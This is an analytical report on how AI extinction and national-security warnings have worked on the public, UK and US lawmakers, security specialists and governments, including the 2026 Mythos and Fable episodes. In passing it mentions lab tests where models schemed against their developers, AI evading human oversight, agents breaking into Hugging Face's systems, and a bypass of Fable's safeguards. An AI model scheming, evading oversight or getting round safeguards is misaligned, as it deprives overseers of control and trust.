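Some critics object to extinction stories even when they work. They say talk of a distant catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and that the distraction suits technology companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the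 style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so here too they did not simply dismiss a message about mass death. The effect was 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as 0.18 of a point more capable of causing immediate harms. If the headlines were a distraction, readers should have become less concerned about those harms. The third experiment found a smaller increase of 0.12, which could have been due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

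One result did suggest that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, three or four would still look significant at the usual 5% level by luck, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and this result then narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that was well within the range of chance.

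These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals stop worrying about bias or deepfakes. But their questions make distraction hard to detect, because a person can rate both kinds of danger highly. Editors and legislative committees have to choose between the two because front-page space and hearings are limited.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that discussing long-term risks does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow budgets and agendas over several years. In a University of Zurich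 press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

### The missing test of national security

No one appears to have published a randomized test of a national security message about AI since the start of 2025, although advocates and their opponents both rely on such messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes randomized tests with 7,867 American adults, but the institute ran them in 2022 and 2023, and all the messages were about AI and bias.

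*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest older test, from 2018. Its security message, a call to stay ahead of China, had no clear effect. That result is little evidence of how people would respond to arguments about misuse or theft. A reader unmoved by an arms race might be alarmed by a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or by the news that Chinese spies can copy an American model.

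Indirect evidence suggests that warnings about national security appeal to conservatives more than many other warnings do. In the Seismic test, the warning about weapons of mass destruction got some of its best scores from Trump voters, and conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. But a warning can be popular without changing people's views, and no survey so far has shown whether a warning about hostile states raises support for testing AI models before release, for putting AI into more weapons, or for both.

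## How lawmakers and security officials respond to the warnings

Most of the evidence about how legislators react to warnings about AI comes from campaigners' own records and from speeches in parliament, because legislators are too few and too busy for the message tests that researchers can run on thousands of ordinary people. ControlAI, a British group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has the fullest records. Since September 2024, its staff have met politicians across the United Kingdom to tell them that AI could cause human extinction.

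### A briefing from start to finish

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes how she briefs lawmakers for ControlAI. She began with no contacts in Parliament. At first she looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow. She then wrote to others too, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If they don't answer, she writes again, many times if necessary, because silence may only mean that nobody has read the email. A member of Parliament (MP) typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

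The meeting lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. Politicians get a briefing their own staff have no time to prepare, and a chance to ask questions they might think are silly. Of those she met, 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of ChatGPT. One staff member told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

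She starts by handing the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, with its list of signatories. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of the AI companies. If she opened by saying that AI could kill everyone, the politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. If the politician suspects the company heads of hype, she points to the independent scientists and to employees who risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

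She explains what worries these people only after that. She says engineers grow AI instead of building it, compares AI with bridges and medicines, and describes laboratory tests in which models schemed against their developers. She keeps the explanation simple because a politician who supports the campaign will have to defend it in his own words. She also looks for unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. She suggests asking such people whether boards always work perfectly.

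Polls and newspaper articles come next, to show that voters care. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of people wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 79% wanted a British AI regulator. These figures don't measure how important the issue is to voters compared with others, which matters more to a politician choosing among dozens of causes.

García Martínez then asks the politician to support ControlAI's campaign statement in public, which also gives the politician something to do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls a politician who interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions the next steps earlier. Finally, she asks which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction to any who are hard to reach, so that each success makes the next meeting easier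 to get.

### What a signature commits a politician to

The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

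Signing the statement commits a lawmaker to less than it may seem. In the sentence about extinction, signatories only report what other people have said, so the sentence is true whether or not those people are right. The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants and now raises with its supporters. The government had already promised the rules, so even a loyal Labour MP could sign. The sentence about security goes furthest, because in it the signatories make their own claim about superintelligence.

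ControlAI's long-term plan explains why the sentence is there. Andrea (2026), who works for ControlAI, writes that the group wants a coalition of countries to treat the development of superintelligence like any other severe national security threat. Those countries could then use inspections, sanctions and other tools that states already use against the spread of nuclear weapons. In securitization theory, these are exceptional measures, and politicians are unlikely to agree to them unless they first accept that the safety of the state is at stake. ControlAI regards superintelligence itself as the threat, whoever builds it, while others fear that China will steal American models.

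Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez recommends quoting this statement.

When she first showed the statement to several MPs and staff, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". People did sign it, which gives some support to Nate Soares's view that advocates should name the worst outcome. But the statement attributes the word to Nobel laureates, which surely made it easier to sign.

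### How many signed, and who agreed to meet

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. They came in roughly equal numbers from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. It had 125 by 5 May 2026, according to a forum post by lgonza and a co-author, both allies of ControlAI. They estimated that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to support it.

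The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and the campaign spread by itself. The numbers fit her account. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. If each had been a first meeting with one undecided politician, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total. Some meetings may have included several politicians, but others probably signed without any briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author credit these emails with only 5 to 10 signatories, or at least 1,000 emails for each.

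Supporters usually introduce colleagues who are likely to agree, which could explain the rise from one in three to nearly one in two even if the briefings did not improve.

The bigger problem is that lawmakers chose whether to meet. ControlAI says it began by writing to all British lawmakers, about 1,700 people if the devolved legislatures are included. Even if each of its 160 meetings was with a different politician, it met only about 9% of them. The success rate covers only people who were willing to spend 45 minutes on AI risk, and some of the others may have stayed away because they thought the idea absurd.

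Politeness also makes the reactions hard to read. Parliamentarians never tell García Martínez "I think this is stupid", so she discounts praise and counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events. That is sensible, but signing, like praise, requires little of a politician. He doesn't have to spend money or vote against his party, and nobody will check what he does afterwards. A signature still has some value, because the members of Congress who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in private were unwilling to do even that much in public.

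### A comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to find out whether 125 signatures is a lot. The comparison isn't independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this, and they conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk.

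They chose the eight for variety in method, size and political setting, and all are well known and fairly successful. The first four columns below give their figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Campaign | Who signed up | Time | Staff working on politicians | Per year | Per year and staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
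| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the European Union) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth, climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against climate targets) | about 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
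| Results UK (global poverty) | more than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | – | – |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown | – | – |

ControlAI has recruited lawmakers quickly for the size of its staff. The Big Ask recruited them faster but had several times as many staff. Only Zero Hour and perhaps the Net Zero Scrutiny Group match ControlAI relative to staff size.

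But the counts mix different kinds of politician. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures, which have no power over national security, and about half of the other 93 are in the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge won 87 in 12. The comparison also favours ControlAI by starting in December 2024, because García Martínez writes that she was already asking for signatures that September. On her dates the campaign took 20 months, and the rate falls from 94 signatories a year to 75.

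lgonza and the co-author reply that ControlAI had the harder task. A poll showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge even started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This is a fair point. They are less convincing when they rate ControlAI's request as "high" commitment and describe the motion that MPs signed for the Big Ask as a low-commitment action. Both involve adding a name to a text. The Big Ask also ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and ControlAI has no law to its credit yet.

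The comparison includes only successful campaigns, which holds ControlAI to a demanding standard. But two of the eight did not recruit parliamentarians, and none was about a new technology. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ControlAI's skill from that of the growing interest in AI during the same months. García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress made politicians more willing to listen.

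According to the post, the AI industry and its allies also had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI between October 2024 and December 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Many of the industry's meetings may have been about investment rather than regulation. But the gap still matters because ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and most of the people ControlAI has recruited are not ministers.

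### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He asked the government to recognise that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban. Baroness Ritchie said she had learned from ControlAI's briefings that no technical solution was in sight. Other speeches included parts of the pitch. Baroness Foster said that AI is grown, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. García Martínez recommends that remark as a talking point.

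But Fairfax hardly needed ControlAI to interest him in the subject. He first spoke about it in the Lords in his twenties, after reading a book by an astrophysicist, and did so again two years before this debate. His question quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library noted in its briefing for members. Several speakers had other worries. Baroness Kidron feared dependence on American companies. Baroness Bennett began by saying she was sceptical of the hype about human-level AI, and talked about power cuts. ControlAI clearly influenced what some members said, but the debate might well have taken place without it.

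ControlAI appears to have played a larger part in the second debate, on 29 January. Lord Hunt, a Labour member, asked what the government would do to bring about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), both he and Foster thanked ControlAI for its support, and Foster asked ministers to make extinction risk a national security priority. She also warned against being "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes", three weeks after Goldsmith had warned of being "left scrambling for retroactive solutions". They may have had the same briefing, or Foster may have remembered his speech.

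Ten members spoke before the minister replied. Five of them (Hunt, Foster, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford) wanted a moratorium or a prohibition. Hunt pointed out that states had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally bad times. The other five had doubts. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president, Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable, and Lord Patel said moratoriums don't work. Lord Stevenson did not want the government to suppress the technology.

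Lord Markham's objection is the most interesting because he accepted the warning. He thought a 10% risk significant and expected superintelligence to be a winner-takes-all contest, so he concluded that Britain must not restrict its own development while North Korea or al-Qaeda continued theirs. But he was arguing against a one-sided moratorium, and Hunt had proposed an international one. A terrorist group is also unlikely to build in secret what the richest companies in the world are still trying to build with hundreds of billions of dollars. Believing the warning seems to have made Markham more afraid of losing the race.

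The government gave much the same answer both times. Ministers praised the AI Security Institute, the state body that had tested more than 30 models, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and promised no new law. On 3 February, Lord Leong replied to Baroness Berger that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He said this would significantly affect the economy and national security, but he did not draw ControlAI's conclusions from it.

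### A "kill switch" and the Canadian hearings

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Computer Weekly called it a "kill switch" because it would let the government shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. It would also require a minister to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft the amendment and publicly backed it, so its role is clearer here than in the debates.

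According to Andrea, the amendment defines superintelligent AI as a system that can endanger national security by itself, get free of human supervision and "upend international stability". Foster had used very similar words in January. The definition is odd because it makes every superintelligent system a security threat. It would exclude a system far cleverer than any human if that system were safe, but it might include a crude one that spread out of control.

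Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. Most of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement did not, since the eleven would be only about a quarter of those signatories even if all of them had signed. On 3 June, UK Parliament's page *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* stated that the House had not considered the amendment, so lgonza and the co-author overstate when they call it the first time Parliament has considered binding powers against catastrophic AI risk. By mid-August the bill had moved to the Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Kidron had proposed a change there to find out whether the bill covers chatbots.

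ControlAI also takes credit for a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Its only staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Of the seven witnesses Andrea names, three work for ControlAI, and others come from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The witness list shows that Canadian legislators were willing to listen to ControlAI and its allies, but not that they held the hearings because of ControlAI. Members of the Lords thanked ControlAI on the record, while the evidence for its role in Canada comes from ControlAI itself and from the comparison.

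### Congress

ControlAI has worked in the United States only since mid-2025, with little more than one full-time person. It counts over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 messages from constituents. Most of the meetings were with staff. By May 2026 the group had met 18 members, about 3% of Congress. Meetings with staff can still be useful, since García Martínez finds that staff ask more questions and are more open about what they don't understand.

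The American request is also harder to accept because ControlAI asks Congress to support a global prohibition on superintelligence, while the British statement's only request is for rules that the government had promised. ControlAI's page on its American work gives no number of supporters, so it is unclear whether Congress is more resistant than Westminster.

Members of Congress also worry about AI without prompting from ControlAI. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met company executives and academics for a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the United States might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered,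 "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the Gladstone report, warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns.

The other members had very different fears. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits before "the house is on fire". John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system with scruples might stop American forces from killing an enemy. Others mentioned pornographic fakes, leaks of government data and the climate. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts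 could attract AI firms.

The roundtable shows that a conservative member will raise the possibility of catastrophe in front of colleagues, but it does not show much agreement on what to do. McGuire and an AI risk advocate might both vote for tests of military AI, but McGuire would want to know whether the system obeys an order to kill, while the advocate would want to know whether anyone can switch it off.

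### Security professionals

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed American security specialists about what they expect from AI. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The institute found respondents through professional networks and other respondents' recommendations, and offered each $150.

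They ranked adversaries' misuse of AI as the leading threat to national security, with 72% placing it in their top three. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, and 39% chose the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI. Their profession may explain why most of them see hostile people as the main danger.

They did not dismiss loss of control, however. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, but a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These answers are compatible if many respondents expect failures of control that people survive. "Outside human control" could describe a single escaped agent as well as a takeover,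 so advocates should not quote the 33% as a forecast of disaster.

In their foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is the survey's most quotable finding, but it has the weakest support. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the size of the risk and the most they would accept. Of those, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The summary's 61% combines the first two groups, but someone whose estimate and limit fall in the same range may well find the risk acceptable. About 25 people, or 23% of everyone surveyed, clearly thought the risk too high.

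Of the 111 respondents, 32% leaned toward safety, 29% toward speed, and 38% wanted a balance. The foreword also describes the group as leaning toward caution, but the gap between safety and speed is about three people. Respondents agreed much more on specific limits. Nearly all (96%) said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI weapons, while 10% were opposed.

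The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that they alone are responsible for the conclusions, and they published results that don't help the campaign, such as the low estimates of extinction risk. They concede that their recruitment method probably attracted people who already thought AI risk was important. This is a more serious problem than the sponsorship, because 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and a typical colonel or intelligence analyst might answer quite differently.

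The survey closed one day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, so these specialists answered before the incident that advocates now cite most was public.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey shows how quickly officials can change their minds after a public event. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and of 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

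Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. The officials had more familiar worries than extinction, most often expecting more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, much like the politicians García Martínez later met in Britain. But their support for regulation had risen by 18 points in one year, and this happened more than a year before ControlAI's first briefing.

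## Whether opinion and policy moved, and why

The American public and local officials became more worried about AI at about the same time, and most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2023. Governments began to act on AI as a security matter later, mainly in 2025 and 2026. The delay alone suggests that the changes in opinion and policy had different causes.

### Opinion since 2023

A trend in opinion is reliable only if pollsters repeat the same question. The most useful long series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share rose to 52% by August 2023 and stayed near that level, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

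Fear of extinction had not grown either by the middle of 2025. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter that called for a pause, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. YouGov (2025) reported 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June. The June poll had 1,112 respondents, and a 6-point change between two polls of that size is barely larger than chance would explain.

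In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The overall share changed little between 2023 and 2026, but among adults under 30 it rose from 30% to 47%.

Support for regulation was already high when pollsters started to track it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey from February and March 2026, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The centre repeated its questions that summer for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Quinnipiac University (2026) has repeated a similar set. Opinion on jobs and data centres has changed more than opinion on regulation.

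| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | +12 |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
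| Gallup: AI will reduce jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | +3 |

The last change in the table could be due to chance, but the change on data centres could not. A different mix of respondents doesn't explain the data centre change either, because 1,241 people answered both Annenberg surveys.

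The salience of AI stayed very low for most of the period. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The nearest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", did not get above 1% between March and September 2026. The September poll began on the first of the month, so it probably missed most of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when David Shor's data showed a jump in salience.

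It is hard to credit AI risk advocates with the rise in concern in 2023, because ChatGPT's first months of mass use, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all fell between two of Pew's surveys. Over the next three years, advocates made far more videos, podcasts and books, but general concern did not rise. Advocates may have kept concern from falling further in the years when Gallup's figure dropped. But if repetition had a large cumulative effect on the public, Pew's figures should show some sign of it by now.

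### How to trace a policy to a message

Advocates could still have influenced governments directly. Their message can only have caused a policy if it came before the decision, but this rules out very little, because people have been warning about AI continuously since 2023. Government documents are better evidence if they repeat something distinctive, such as an unusual proposal or a citation. Decision-makers may also explain what changed their minds, though ministers prefer to credit evidence and campaigners their own work. It is hardest to work out what would have happened without the advocates. One way is to look at a similar government that heard the same message and did not act.

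Suppose there is a 50% chance that advocates influenced a letter from some legislators. If 90% of the letters they influence mention national security, but so do 80% of other letters, finding a mention of it raises the probability only to 53%. If 40% of the letters they influence cite an advocate's paper, and 5% of other letters do, finding a citation raises it from 50% to 89%. Even if the advocates did influence the letter, the legislators might still have written one without them, but with different requests.

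### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, turned Britain's AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised stronger protection against "the risks AI poses to national security and crime". The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and have a new team on criminal misuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to eWeek, its stated aim when it opened in 2023 was to explore "all the risks", including social harms.

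Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government changed little more than the institute's name.

The one clear sign of the scientists' warnings is in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement made ten days later. In it, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves". That possibility is a reason to have an institute, but it doesn't explain why "safety" was removed from its name.

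The timing suggests that American politics and British hopes for growth influenced Kyle's announcement. He made it days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day and presented both as ways to help the economy. He did not say that Vance had influenced him, so Vance's influence is inferred.

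In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Britain's Labour government had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name within the previous four months, replacing it with "security". The most likely common cause is that "safety" had become politically awkward.

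### Thirty-five members of Congress

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially gave access only to a limited group of organisations. Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about the model on 13 May (Office of Representative Latta, 2026).

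They asked him to prepare for a flood of reports about software flaws, to help trusted defenders get early access to such models, and to watch for sudden jumps in what AI can do. They warned that China would almost certainly try to steal comparable systems, and wanted to protect American infrastructure "before our adversaries use these tools against us".

In their footnotes, the members cited Anthropic and OpenAI several times, along with two papers that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had published in August 2025. They cited Miles Brundage's paper for their request to find and fix flaws before adversaries do, and Sella Nevo's when they asked about secure facilities for future models. Both papers were eight months old when Mythos appeared. Outsiders therefore had proposals ready when Congress became alarmed, and very probably helped shape what it asked for.

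The evidence that outsiders caused the letter is weaker. Two days earlier, ARI (2026) had written to President Trump that Mythos revealed "the broad national security risks of frontier models". But ARI wanted to move beyond voluntary oversight, and the House members asked for a voluntary framework. On the same day as the members, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent officials his own letter about Mythos and competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). The simplest explanation for so many letters in one week is that the senders were all reacting to Mythos.

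The members were also reacting to what its maker, Anthropic, said about it. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, and Anthropic withheld the details of many of them, so the members had to rely heavily on the company's account. The announcement reported a new capability and also came from an interested party, and nobody can fully separate the effects of those two facts.

### An order called off and then signed

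Mythos also alarmed the White House. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal account reposted by SarkariForms, describes an April briefing that contributed to Vance's concern about the latest models. He then told the heads of the main AI companies on a call that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to people familiar with the call.

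The White House drafted an executive order and invited company heads to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and passed on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump said publicly that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, and an unnamed source called the order "just something doomers wanted". At that point, association with AI risk advocates was apparently a reason to reject the policy.

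Trump signed an order twelve days later. Pompilio (2026) describes the text in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* as nearly identical to the leaked draft, though the period for early government access was cut from 90 days to at most 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by praising deregulation, then adds that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". Most of it is about strengthening the government's own computers. Developers may give the government early access to their most capable models, but Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

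Nobody has explained on the record why Trump changed his mind. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, reportedly wanted the order signed. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had written to ask for compulsory tests. They did not get the tests, but their letter may have convinced Trump that part of his base would welcome some action.

The best comparison is with the same administration a year earlier. Advocates were already warning about hackers and biological weapons, yet Trump had revoked Biden's testing rules on his first day back in office and Vance was mocking concern about safety. By April 2026, the models had changed much more than the warnings. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the National Security Agency had said Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems"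 within hours. This account of a government test is thirdhand, but even a much milder result would have alarmed officials who did not follow podcasts about AI.

The Week's *AI* summarises an argument that two other changes helped: other countries had begun to write rules, and Sacks had lost his post as AI adviser in March. His departure probably made the order easier to draft, but it can't have mattered too much, because he could still stop the signing with a phone call in May.

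Here too, outsiders had already worked out some of the details. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the account of the cancelled signing, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had proposed a similar period of early access.

### The action against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

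According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited "national security authorities" but gave no specific details of its concern. A Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. Bloomberg later published his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted nearly every foreigner in the world, and that he did not explain what military use he feared.

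Anthropic thought the real trigger was a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

None of these accounts mentions advocates campaigning for the action. Anthropic's own warnings probably contributed to it, because the company had said in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

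A quarrel between Anthropic and the administration is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military use of its models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which weakens this explanation. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, so the quarrel may explain why the government treated it more severely, even if it doesn't explain the government's concern.

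In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that his department had assessed "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic made security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports.

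Public pressure is an unlikely explanation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey taken about a week after the order, found that 80% of respondents said the government should be able to block a risky system, but 56% did not know enough about the dispute to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more.

### Other causes

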